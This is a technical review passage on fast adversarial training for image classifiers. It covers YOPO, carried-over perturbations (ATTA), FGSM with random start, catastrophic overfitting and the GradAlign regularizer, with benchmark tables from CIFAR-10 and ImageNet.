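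Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, made most attack steps cheaper by computing only part of the gradient. Their method, YOPO, relies on the fact that a perturbation enters the network only through its first layer. Call the first layer h and the rest of the network g, so that f(x + δ) = g(h(x + δ)). The chain rule then splits the image gradient into two parts:

∇_δ ℓ = J(x + δ)ᵀ · p

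J contains the derivatives of the first layer's outputs with respect to the pixels, and using it takes little compute. The vector p is the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. Computing p requires a forward and backward pass through all the other layers, which accounts for nearly all the compute in an attack step.

YOPO-m-n works as follows for each batch:

1. Compute p with a full pass at the current perturbation.
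2. Hold p fixed and update δ n times, using only the first layer.
3. Repeat both steps until p has been computed m times.
4. Add up the weight gradients at the m perturbations reached along the way, and update the weights once.

YOPO-5-3 therefore makes 15 updates to δ from five values of p. PGD training uses the intermediate perturbations only to reach the last one, whereas YOPO also trains on them. Zhang and colleagues noted that free training is almost the same as YOPO-m-1, except that it updates the weights after every pass. They derived YOPO from optimal control theory, treating the layers as successive moments in time, but the chain rule is enough to explain the algorithm.

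Treating p as constant is an approximation, because changing δ alters the signals in every later layer and therefore p itself. Holding p fixed should do little harm if δ changes only slightly before the next full pass, and more harm if n or the step size is large or the loss curves sharply.

The n first-layer updates may also be no more effective than one larger update. In many residual networks, the first layer is a plain convolution, which is linear, so J is the same for every δ. If p is also fixed, all n updates go in the same direction and amount to one step n times as long, clipped to the budget. YOPO-5-3 with steps of 2/255 would then be equivalent to a five-step attack with steps of 6/255.

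On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained a wide 34-layer network with YOPO-5-3 in 476 minutes and measured 47.98% accuracy under PGD-20. PGD-10 training took 2,713 minutes and gave 47.04%. YOPO-3-5 also makes 15 updates but computes p three times instead of five. It took 299 minutes and gave 43.04%, so recomputing p more often seems to matter more than making extra updates between computations.

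Much of the time saved came from training for fewer epochs rather than from the first-layer method. The YOPO runs lasted 40 epochs and the PGD runs 105. An epoch took about 11.9 minutes with YOPO-5-3 and 25.8 with PGD-10, so the faster attack sped up training about 2.2 times and the shorter schedule another 2.6 times. The experiments with the TRADES loss give a fairer comparison because they all ran for 105 epochs, on a smaller network. YOPO-3-4 took 259 minutes and scored 46.13% under PGD-20, while a standard ten-step attack took 633 minutes and scored 44.50%. YOPO-3-4 was therefore about 2.4 times faster, with no loss of measured robustness.

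Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, analysed how long YOPO can hold p fixed. They derived a limit on the error of the attack that has the form

A · r^(mn+1) + B · (n − 1)²

where A and B are positive constants and r is between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks as the attack makes more updates. The second comes from using an outdated p, and grows with the number of updates between full passes. Raising m always lowers the limit, but raising n helps only up to a point. In their MNIST experiments with m = 5 and m = 10, robust accuracy fell quickly once n passed a certain value.

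The proof assumes that the loss has a single peak within the budget and that the network is smooth, which rules out ReLU, the most common activation function. Mądry and colleagues had found many separate peaks, so the formula is more useful as a guide to choosing m and n than as a guarantee.

### Keeping perturbations between epochs

Neither free training nor YOPO reuses an image's perturbation from one epoch to the next. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, stored each image's perturbation and continued the attack from it in the next epoch. If the network changes little between epochs, the attack can become strong while taking only one step per epoch.

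To test this, they attacked a partly trained network with adversarial examples made on its versions from the three previous epochs. By their measures of error rate and loss, these examples transferred at a rate above 0.93, where 1 would mean they kept their full strength. Examples from separately trained networks transferred less well. On CIFAR-10, accumulating one attack step per epoch over ten epochs raised the loss as much as a fresh 12-step attack. On MNIST, 40 epochs of single steps matched a fresh 35-step attack.

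Training programs usually flip and shift images at random, so a stored perturbation no longer lines up with its image when that image comes up again. The training method, ATTA, records each flip and shift, reverses it after the attack, and stores the perturbation aligned with the original image. Without this step, robust accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 50.96% to 42.55%. Turning off the random flips and shifts altogether gave 41.64%.

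Weights also change quickly early in training, which makes old perturbations useless or misleading. On CIFAR-10, ATTA therefore discarded all stored perturbations every ten epochs and began new ones.

Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on one type of GPU, using a wide 34-layer network and a budget of about 8/255. The number after ATTA is the number of attack steps per epoch, and accuracies are in percent.

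| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-1 | 93.18 | 22.30 | 435 |
| PGD-10 | 87.49 | 47.07 | 2,027 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.54 | 47.68 | 640 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.43 | 48.24 | 335 |
| ATTA-1 | 85.71 | 50.96 | 134 |
| ATTA-10 | 83.80 | 54.33 | 690 |

ATTA-1 was 15 times as fast as PGD-10 and scored almost four points higher. But with the same number of attack steps per batch, PGD still took about three times as long as ATTA (3.2 times with one step and 2.9 times with ten). That factor of three probably came from the schedule and other settings, because Zheng and colleagues ran ATTA for only 40 epochs and the other methods with their creators' code and recommended settings. The remaining factor of about five came from carrying perturbations over, which let ATTA use one attack step instead of ten. The different schedules may also explain some of the gain in robustness.

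With the TRADES loss, ATTA-1 fell slightly short of the ten-step attack (54.50% against 56.60%), but ATTA-3 came within a quarter of a point of it in 320 minutes instead of 2,028. The original version of YOPO-3-4 for TRADES did not converge when Zheng and colleagues ran it. On ImageNet, at a budget of 2/255, ATTA with two steps matched free training under PGD-50 (43.6% against 43.4%) but had lower clean accuracy (60.7% against 64.4%). ATTA took 97 hours on a single 2080 Ti GPU.

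Liu and colleagues proposed a similar scheme that takes one step per epoch and restarts from the original image after a fixed number of epochs. On CIFAR-10, it cut training time by 76% and scored 43.7% under a 20-step attack, compared with 46.8% for multi-step training. The result is more modest than that of Zheng and colleagues, but it supports the claim that perturbations remain useful from one epoch to the next.

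The main new requirement is storage for the perturbations. For CIFAR-10, with images padded to 40 × 40 pixels, they come to 240 million numbers, or about 1 GB at standard precision. ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels would need about 190 billion numbers, or nearly 800 GB. Carrying perturbations over should also work poorly in very short runs, in which each image appears only a few times, and when training alters the images in ways that a program can't reverse.

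### Weak attacks first, strong attacks later

All these methods try to imitate a strong attack throughout training. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, found that a strong attack can be unnecessary at first, and even harmful. They needed a way to measure how well an attack had solved the inner problem, and used

c(δ) = ε · ‖∇‖₁ − ⟨δ, ∇⟩

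Here ∇ is the loss gradient at x + δ, ‖∇‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and ⟨δ, ∇⟩ is the sum of each entry of δ times the matching entry of ∇. The result is the most the loss could still rise within the budget if the loss were linear from x + δ onward. For example, a pixel that has moved up by 6/255 of a possible 8/255 and has a gradient entry of 3 contributes (8 − 6)/255 × 3, or about 0.024. The total is zero when every pixel has reached the limit in the direction of its gradient, or when the gradient is zero.

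A low value normally means a strong attack. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD-10, test images with lower values had higher loss and lower accuracy. However, the measure would mislead under gradient masking, where a near-zero gradient gives a nearly perfect value even though the attack has failed.

Wang and colleagues found that PGD reached low values more easily early in training than later, and suspected that the network was overfitting to strong attacks too soon. They then replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. This schedule saves about 14% of the passes, because 100 of the 120 epochs still use ten attack steps.

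Their full method gradually lowers the target value of c, from 0.5 at the start to zero at epoch 100, and stops attacking each image once it meets the target. Using a wide network on CIFAR-10, they reported 48.70% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Clean accuracy was lower, at 85.03% against 87.3%. Under a 30-step attack with a different loss, robust accuracy was only slightly higher, at 47.27% against 46.8%.

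The schedule did better than a simpler one that Cai and colleagues proposed in 2018, which increases the number of PGD steps during training. Cai's schedule scored 46.06% under PGD-20 and 42.28% under the 30-step attack. A fixed number of steps can produce weak examples for some images and strong ones for others, whereas the target controls their strength directly.

Wang and colleagues aimed for robustness and reported no training times in their main results. As written, their algorithm keeps processing a batch until every image meets the target or the attack reaches ten steps, so one slow image can cancel most of the time saved. A program could drop finished images, but would then have to regroup the rest to keep the GPU busy. The benefit also shrank at a budget of 2/255, where the inner problem is easier and weak and strong attacks differ less. At large budgets, a long phase of weak attacks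 risks training the network to resist only those attacks, as FGSM training had done.

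## January 2020: one attack step from a random start

Free training takes full-length FGSM steps, yet its networks were usually robust to PGD, while FGSM-trained networks were not. In January 2020, Wong and colleagues investigated why. Free training starts each attack from the perturbation left over from the previous batch, whereas FGSM starts from the unaltered image. A perturbation made for other images is a poor starting point, so they guessed that any start away from the clean image might work. When they started FGSM from random noise, single-step training began to work.

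### The method

Researchers now call the method FGSM-RS, for "random start". It does the following for each batch:

```
1  δ ← random noise, uniform between −ε and ε for each pixel value
2  δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇_δ ℓ(f(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε)
3  θ ← θ − τ · ∇_θ ℓ(f(x + δ), y)
```

The recommended step size α is 1.25ε, or 10/255 for the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Lines 2 and 3 take one pass each, so each update takes two passes.

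The step is longer than the budget because a step of exactly ε from a random point often stops short of the limit. With a step of 10/255, a pixel reaches the limit unless the noise had moved it more than 2/255 in the opposite direction. This means 62.5% of pixels reach the limit, and the rest end between 2/255 and 8/255 from their original values. A step of 16/255 would push every pixel to the limit.

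Tramèr and colleagues tried a random start in 2017, but they moved every pixel by exactly half the budget and used a gradient step of the same length. Wong and colleagues compared this scheme with their own, which used uniform noise and a longer gradient step, on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 with ten random seeds. The 2017 scheme averaged 34.6% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs must have ended near zero and others far above the average. Lengthening the gradient step alone gave 26.5%, and switching to uniform noise alone gave 72.9%. Both changes together gave 86.2%, with a standard deviation below one point.

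### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiment used an 18-layer network and a budget of 8/255. The test attack was PGD-50 with ten restarts, and every run used the same faster training recipe. Accuracies are in percent.

| Training | Clean | PGD-50, 10 restarts | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, zero start | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| FGSM, start from previous batch's perturbation | 86.02 | 42.37 | 12.2 |
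| FGSM, random start | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38 | 46.18 | 20.9 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

Changing only the starting point raised robust accuracy from 0% to 44%. Starting from leftover perturbations worked almost as well as starting from random noise, which fits the guess that the exact starting point matters little.

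Robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255, but steps larger than 11/255 gave 0%. The recommended setting is therefore close to the point of failure, and small changes to the training recipe could cause a run to fail.

### Is it as good as PGD training?

One step from a random start gave most of the robustness of PGD training for much less computation. Wong and colleagues described it as just as effective, but with the same network and recipe, PGD-7 scored 50.69%, 4.6 points higher than their method, and took 5.7 times as long to train. Their claim holds against the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, but that figure came from a different network, an older training recipe and a weaker test attack.

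In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) made the same objection a few months later. They gave PGD training a longer schedule and kept the best network from each run. On the 18-layer network, PGD training reached 51.74% robust accuracy in 166 minutes, and FGSM-RS reached 46.14% in 12 minutes. The gap was larger on a wide 34-layer network, at 54.10% against 46.36%. On CIFAR-100, however, FGSM-RS was slightly more robust (27.50% against 26.60%), although its clean accuracy was about six points lower.

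The robustness from FGSM-RS training was mostly real. One MNIST network was small enough to check exactly. After FGSM-RS training, it was robust to every perturbation of up to 0.1 on 96.8% of test images, compared with 96.7% after PGD training. Croce and Hein tested the released CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack and measured a robust accuracy of 43.21%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, and the free-trained network of Shafahi and colleagues scored 41.47%. These networks differ in size, so the ranking is weak evidence about the training methods.

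AutoAttack lowered the single-step network's score more on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, from the reported 88.77% to 82.93%, but it lowered the score of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network by only about one point. PGD had therefore overstated the single-step network's robustness at this large budget.

### Where the speed-up came from

The paper's main result was a CIFAR-10 network that reached 45% robust accuracy after six minutes of training. The original PGD-7 code took 4,966 minutes, or nearly three and a half days, on the same machine. That is about 780 times as long, but the single-step attack accounts for little of the speedup.

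Wong and colleagues borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition to train ordinary networks as quickly and cheaply as possible. The first was a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero. They set the maximum as high as they could without making the training loss diverge. The second was half precision, which stores most numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 and runs much faster on GPUs with circuits designed for it. Both techniques also work with PGD and free training, so Wong and colleagues found the shortest run in which each method reached 45%.

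| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Minutes to about 45% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-7, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free, m = 8, original code | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD-7, new recipe | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free, m = 8, new recipe | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| FGSM-RS, new recipe | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

PGD-7 training became about 284 times faster with the same number of attack steps. Cutting the run from 205 epochs to 10 accounts for a factor of 20.5, and faster epochs account for a factor of 13.9. Replacing PGD-7 with FGSM-RS then made training another 2.8 times faster. An epoch of FGSM-RS needs a quarter as many passes as an epoch of PGD-7, but FGSM-RS took 15 epochs to reach the target instead of 10.

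*Fast adversarial training using FGSM*, the notes Wong, Rice and Kolter published with their code, credits the learning rate and half precision with reducing PGD training from about 3.5 days to just over an hour. That explanation leaves out the change to a smaller network. Half precision probably explains only a small part of the faster epochs, since it reduced training time by 17% for FGSM-RS and 26% for free training in the ImageNet experiments. Most of the 13.9-fold speedup per epoch therefore probably came from the smaller network and more efficient code.

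In the table, free training was about seven times as fast as PGD-7 with the original code, but with the new recipe the two methods took the same time and the same number of passes (31,280). Free training gained less from the cyclic learning rate and still needed many epochs, so it lost its advantage once PGD training could use a short schedule.

A target of 45% also favours FGSM-RS, because the method can reach it. If the target had been 50%, only PGD-7 would have reached it in these experiments.

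### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues compared FGSM-RS with free training, using a 50-layer network and four 2080 Ti GPUs. They added two more techniques from DAWNBench. They removed weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from the batch normalization layers, and they trained on smaller images first, with six epochs at 160 pixels, six at 352 and three at full size. The test attack was again PGD-50 with ten restarts. The accuracies below are in percent.

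| Budget | Training | Clean | Robust | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | FGSM-RS | 60.90 | 43.43 | 12.1 |
| 2/255 | Free, m = 4 | 64.37 | 43.28 | 52.2 |
| 4/255 | FGSM-RS | 55.45 | 30.18 | 12.1 |
| 4/255 | Free, m = 4 | 60.42 | 31.08 | 52.2 |

FGSM-RS matched free training's robustness at the smaller budget and was about a point less robust at the larger one. Its clean accuracy was 3.5 to 5 points lower. The comparison didn't include a PGD-trained network, so it doesn't show how much robustness FGSM-RS lost by taking only one step.

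The times also overstate the difference between the methods, because free training ran at full precision. With half precision it took 38.8 hours, about 3.2 times as long as FGSM-RS. Almost all the remaining difference arose because free training processed each image 92 times, compared with 30 times for FGSM-RS (15 epochs with two passes each). One pass over the whole dataset took an average of about 24 minutes with FGSM-RS and 25 minutes with free training.

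When free training used the whole FGSM-RS recipe and the same amount of computation, it reached at most 27.81% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255, compared with 30.18% for FGSM-RS. Wong and colleagues cautioned that they had not tuned the recipe for free training, and that more epochs might close the gap.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Mądry and colleagues had tested finished networks, which left open whether FGSM training ever produced any robustness. Wong and colleagues tested networks during training and found that it did. A network trained from a zero start was reasonably robust at first, but then its accuracy under PGD fell to 0% within a couple of epochs. They called this collapse catastrophic overfitting.

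Their definition refers to accuracy on the training images, which distinguishes the collapse from ordinary overfitting, where a network does well on its training data and worse on new data. A collapsed network fails even on its training images when the attack is stronger than the one used in training, so it has overfitted to the attack.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, described another problem that is easy to confuse with the collapse, which they called robust overfitting. During a long run, robustness on test images declines while robustness on training images keeps improving, so no test on the training images can detect the problem. It affects PGD training too. When they trained with FGSM-RS for 200 epochs, the recommended step of 10/255 eventually led to a collapse. Shortening the step to 7/255 prevented this, but robust accuracy still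 fell from 46.3% at its best to 40.2% at the end.

Training can collapse for reasons other than a zero start. The notes with the code also list steps that are too long, random starts that cover too little of the budget, and long runs that end with very small learning rates. The last of these limits FGSM-RS itself, whose random start had made single-step training work for 30 epochs. Li and colleagues ran it with 25 random seeds on a 100-epoch schedule that lowered the learning rate at epochs 50 and 75, and every run collapsed before epoch 70.

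Even a 30-epoch run sometimes collapsed. Li and colleagues tested networks every ten batches near the end of training and found that an apparently stable run also lost its robustness abruptly. It recovered within a few batches, so tests at the end of each epoch didn't reveal the loss. The researchers suggested that the random start usually helps the attack find a useful direction again after a collapse, but that this becomes less likely as training goes on. To check, they trained with FGSM from a zero start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robustness dropped. The network recovered each time, so a random start wasn't essential if something else restored a useful attack.

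### Stopping early

The training loss gives no warning of a collapse, so at the end of each epoch Wong and colleagues attacked a single batch of training images with PGD-5, without restarts. If accuracy under this attack suddenly drops, the program stops training and keeps the weights from before the collapse. The test adds only about six passes to an epoch of 782. One batch of 128 images gives a rough estimate of robust accuracy, which is enough to detect a fall from around 40% to zero.

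Stopping early recovers much of the lost robustness but greatly reduces clean accuracy. With a zero start, the saved network scored 71.14% on clean images and 38.86% under PGD. With a random start and a step of 16/255, it scored 70.93% and 40.38%. The FGSM-RS run that finished normally scored 83.81% and 46.06%.

The learning-rate schedule probably explains most of the loss. Judging by the training times, the zero-start runs stopped after about 19 of 30 epochs, when the learning rate was still more than half its maximum. Networks usually improve a good deal as the learning rate falls towards zero, and these runs missed most of that phase.

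The test attack also has to be strong enough to detect the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a collapse in which accuracy under PGD-3 rose to 86% while the network failed against PGD-10, so shortening the test to save a few passes could hide the collapse.

Li and colleagues used a similar test to repair the network and continue training. Every 20 batches, their program measured robust accuracy on a batch of validation images. If accuracy had dropped by more than ten points, it trained on the next 20 batches with PGD-10 instead of a single step. This allowed FGSM-RS to run on the longer schedule and raised robust accuracy from 46.14% to 48.43%, but increased training time from 12 minutes to 28.

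They then used this method for the first 70 epochs, with the budget halved to 4/255, and switched to PGD at the full budget for fewer than ten more epochs. This reached 53.09% in 41 minutes, compared with 51.74% in 166 minutes for PGD training. Most of a run could therefore use a single-step attack without losing robustness, as long as the run ended with PGD. Wang and colleagues had found the same in 2019 with a much shorter FGSM phase.

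### Why the random start might help

Wong and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples in training need to cover the whole range of allowed perturbations. FGSM from a zero start changes nearly every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, and the scheme of Tramèr and colleagues changes each pixel by −ε, 0 or +ε. A network could learn to resist only those values and remain vulnerable to the ones in between. Starting from uniform noise also produces intermediate values.

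They had some evidence for this. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, many of the pixel changes ended between zero and the limit, whereas on a robust network most ended close to the limit. The failure at a step of 16/255 also fits, since a step that long pushes every pixel to the limit and removes the variety that the noise had added.

Some of their other results fit less well. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.37% robust accuracy with a step of 8/255. If the first perturbation was zero, as in free training, nearly every pixel change in that run was −ε, 0 or +ε, yet the network did not collapse. The recommended step of 10/255 also changes every pixel by at least 2/255, which leaves a gap in the middle of the budget. A step of 8/255 leaves no such gap, but it gave lower robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues presented the idea as a hypothesis, and Andriushchenko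 and Flammarion tested it directly and rejected it in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (July 2020).

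## July 2020: the collapse traced to lost local linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested Wong and colleagues' explanation of the random start and looked for the cause of the collapse. They kept the same kind of 18-layer network, the 30-epoch recipe and the test attack (PGD-50 with ten restarts), but trained and tested at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255, with five random seeds for each.

### Where each method fails

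At perturbation budgets up to 6/255, plain FGSM training, which starts each attack at the unaltered image, produced models nearly as robust as those from PGD-10 training. With the random start, FGSM training worked up to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. The usual budget of 8/255 therefore falls in the narrow range where FGSM training works only with the random start.

Free training and PGD-2 training also collapsed, but at larger budgets. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison at every second budget. Its figures below are robust accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs.

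| Training | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 14/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 56.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FGSM-RS | 54.87 | 46.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Free, m = 8 | 53.18 | 46.03 | 39.87 | 22.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PGD-2 | 57.39 | 49.58 | 43.30 | 38.13 | 22.89 | 9.60 |
| PGD-10 | 58.85 | 51.33 | 45.02 | 39.93 | 36.02 | 32.22 |

Some of these averages combine successful and failed runs. Free training at 12/255 has a standard deviation of 16.26 points, which is consistent with two runs near 34.5% and one at zero. Near the largest perturbations a method can handle, whether a run collapses can depend on the random seed.

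The methods worked over narrower ranges of perturbation sizes on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They performed about equally well up to 4/255, but at 8/255 FGSM-RS ended with 95.38% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. At 12/255, all five free-trained networks assigned every image to the same class.

Stopping training before the collapse preserved only part of the robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, FGSM-RS with early stopping reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training.

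### Diversity or length

To test whether the random start works by adding variety to the pixel changes, Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed that variety from PGD training. They ran the ten-step attack as usual, then set every pixel's change to −ε or +ε before training on the image. At ε = 8/255, the networks reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training. FGSM training uses the same two values and ended at 0.00%. A network can therefore become robust without training on intermediate values, provided that the attack finds good signs.

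Their own explanation was that the random start makes perturbations shorter, because some pixels stop short of the limit. Their Lemma 1 gives the expected length for a step size α between 0 and 2ε:

E‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · √( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

Here d is the number of pixel values and ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing this length by √d gives a typical change per pixel value.

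The result can be checked by hand for the recommended step of 1.25ε at a budget of 8/255. In units of 1/255, 62.5% of pixels change by the limit of 8, so their squared change is 64. The changes to the other 37.5% are evenly spread between 2 and 8, and their squares average 28. The overall average is 0.625 × 64 + 0.375 × 28 = 50.5, and its square root is about 7.1, so the random start shortens the typical change from 8/255 to about 7.1/255. Wong and colleagues had seen training collapse with a step of 16/255, for which the formula gives 8/255, the same as plain FGSM.

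The proof assumes that the sign of each pixel's gradient is independent of the noise on that pixel, which is only approximately true. The main conclusion still holds, because clipping limits the change to each pixel to at most ε, so the perturbation cannot be longer than FGSM's.

The perturbation's length matters because FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss. When the loss is smooth but curved, the approximation's error grows roughly with the square of that length, so reducing the length from 8 to 7.1 reduces the error by about a fifth. Common networks are not smooth everywhere, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured the error directly. They took perturbations that changed every pixel by the maximum allowed amount and set growing fractions of the entries to zero. The error depended strongly on the remaining length, even though the largest pixel change stayed the same.

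If the length of the perturbation matters most, FGSM with a slightly shorter step should work as well as FGSM-RS, without any randomness. With early stopping, plain FGSM with a 7/255 step gave 45.35% robust accuracy at the 8/255 budget, and FGSM-RS gave 45.60%. The full 8/255 step gave 36.35%. But a shorter step is only a partial remedy, because the attack never reaches the outer part of the budget.

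The match is close, but early stopping selects a network from before any collapse, so the test doesn't show that the two methods are equally stable. The paper's other results suggest that they aren't. By Lemma 1, FGSM-RS at a budget of 9/255 produces typical changes of 8.0/255, the same as plain FGSM at 8/255. FGSM-RS still worked at 9/255, while plain FGSM collapsed at 8/255.

Variety in pixel values is unnecessary when the attack is strong, but later experiments gave stronger evidence that noise helps a weak attack by doing more than shortening the perturbation. De Jorge and colleagues added noise of up to twice the budget before the FGSM step and did not clip the result. At a budget of 8/255, the typical change was then about 12.2/255, much larger than FGSM's, yet training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at any budget up to 16/255. Training with longer steps and no noise did collapse. Niu,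 Zhang and colleagues (*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, 2022) also prevented the collapse with noise that did not shorten the perturbation.

### Gradient alignment

A single FGSM step finds the worst perturbation if the loss is locally linear, meaning that its gradient is the same at every point within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network comes to this with a quantity they called gradient alignment:

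gradient alignment = E[ cos( ∇ₓℓ(x), ∇ₓℓ(x + η) ) ]

The noise η is drawn uniformly between −ε and ε for each pixel value. The cosine of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their cosine is close to 0.

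The cosine ignores the gradients' lengths. This suits FGSM because if only the length of the gradient changed, the loss would still be highest at the corner FGSM chooses. But the measure averages over random points, so it could miss a small region where the loss curves sharply.

Teymourian and colleagues connected a close relative of this measure to curvature. Theirs compares the gradient before the attack step with the gradient after it. For a small step of size α in a direction v,

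1 − cos ≈ (α²/2) · ( ‖(Hv)⊥‖ / ‖g‖ )²

where g is the gradient, H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv perpendicular to g. Over the step the gradient changes by about αHv. The part of this change along g only lengthens or shortens the gradient, while the perpendicular part turns it. A low cosine therefore means that the loss curves strongly compared with its slope.

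### The collapse at epoch 23

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked gradient alignment on test images while training with plain FGSM at a budget of 8/255. For most of the run, FGSM's single step was almost as effective as PGD's many steps, and the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times that under FGSM.

Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Within the same epoch, gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. The cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped too, so FGSM's single step no longer pointed towards the adversarial examples that PGD found. In PGD-10 training, alignment declined gradually. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reported the same contrast using a different measure of linearity, with multi-step TRADES training as the stable case.

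Measurements taken once per epoch can't show whether local linearity or robustness fell first. Teymourian and colleagues measured individual batches and found that gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Pan found that the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped, and that the drop took only 75 batches. Lost linearity could therefore be a cause of the collapse, although an earlier change in the weights might have caused both.

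### A network with four filters

The collapse also occurs in very small networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used FGSM at a budget of 10/255 to train a network with a single convolutional layer of four 3 × 3 filters, followed directly by the output layer. It collapsed around epoch 6 in the same way as the 18-layer network.

Because there were only four filters, the researchers could inspect each one. After the collapse, one had become a variant of the Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing a pixel with its neighbours and strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. This filter and its outgoing weights kept growing, while the other three filters did not. When the researchers set it to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse.

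A noisy filter can spoil the gradient because of the ReLU function that follows it, which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. A patch of the image contributes to the gradient only if the filter's output there is positive. For a network with a single filter, the alignment between the clean image and a noisy copy is

cos = Σ uᵢ²aᵢbᵢ / √( Σ uᵢ²aᵢ · Σ uᵢ²bᵢ )

where uᵢ is the outgoing weight for patch i, aᵢ is 1 if the patch is active in the clean image and 0 otherwise, and bᵢ is the same for the noisy copy.

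The Laplace-like filter gave mostly negative outputs on clean images, but a little noise made nearly half of them positive. For example, with equal outgoing weights, if 4 of 100 patches are active in the clean image, 50 in the noisy copy, and 2 in both, the cosine between the two gradients is 2/√(4 × 50), or about 0.14. The noise has changed which patches determine the gradient, so FGSM computes its step from patches that have little influence once the image changes.

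Niu and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found a Laplace-like filter after FGSM training. They found none when they trained with added noise or a penalty for low alignment. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse.

Their Lemma 2 helps explain why FGSM training works at first. It considers a one-layer network with random Gaussian weights and zero biases, in the limit of many filters and image patches:

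gradient alignment ≥ max{ 1 − √2 · √E[ exp( −⟨ŵ, z⟩²/ε² ) ], 0.5 }

Here z is a random patch with pixel values between 0 and 1, and ŵ is a filter scaled to length 1. Noise changes the gradient only where it flips the sign of a filter's output. If typical outputs ⟨ŵ, z⟩ are much larger than ε, this rarely happens, so the exponential is close to zero and alignment is close to 1. Alignment is at least 0.5 for any budget, because the noise is symmetric and leaves an active patch active at least half the time.

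Simulations with small random networks gave alignment values between 0.7 and 1.0 for budgets up to 0.1, or about 25/255. The 18-layer network also started at 0.85. FGSM training therefore begins with a network on which a single step works well, but nothing in its loss function keeps the network that way. The lemma covers only initialization, so it doesn't predict when alignment will fail.

### GradAlign

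Since they could not remove a faulty filter from a deep network, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty for low alignment to the training loss. They called the method GradAlign:

ℓ(f(x + δ_FGSM), y) + λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓℓ(x), ∇ₓℓ(x + η) ) ]

The first term is ordinary FGSM training with a full-length step. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that is zero when the two gradients point the same way. The penalty did little for robustness when used without FGSM examples.

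The results on CIFAR-10 are averages of five runs without early stopping, in percent.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | PGD-50, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD-50, 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 85.16 | 0.02 | 73.76 | 0.00 |
| FGSM-RS | 84.32 | 45.10 | 72.18 | 0.00 |
| Free, m = 8 | 77.92 | 45.90 | 48.10 | 0.00 |
| PGD-2 | 82.15 | 48.43 | 68.65 | 9.92 |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 81.00 | 47.58 | 58.46 | 28.88 |
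| PGD-2 + GradAlign | 81.16 | 47.76 | 61.38 | 29.80 |
| PGD-10 | 81.88 | 50.04 | 60.28 | 33.24 |

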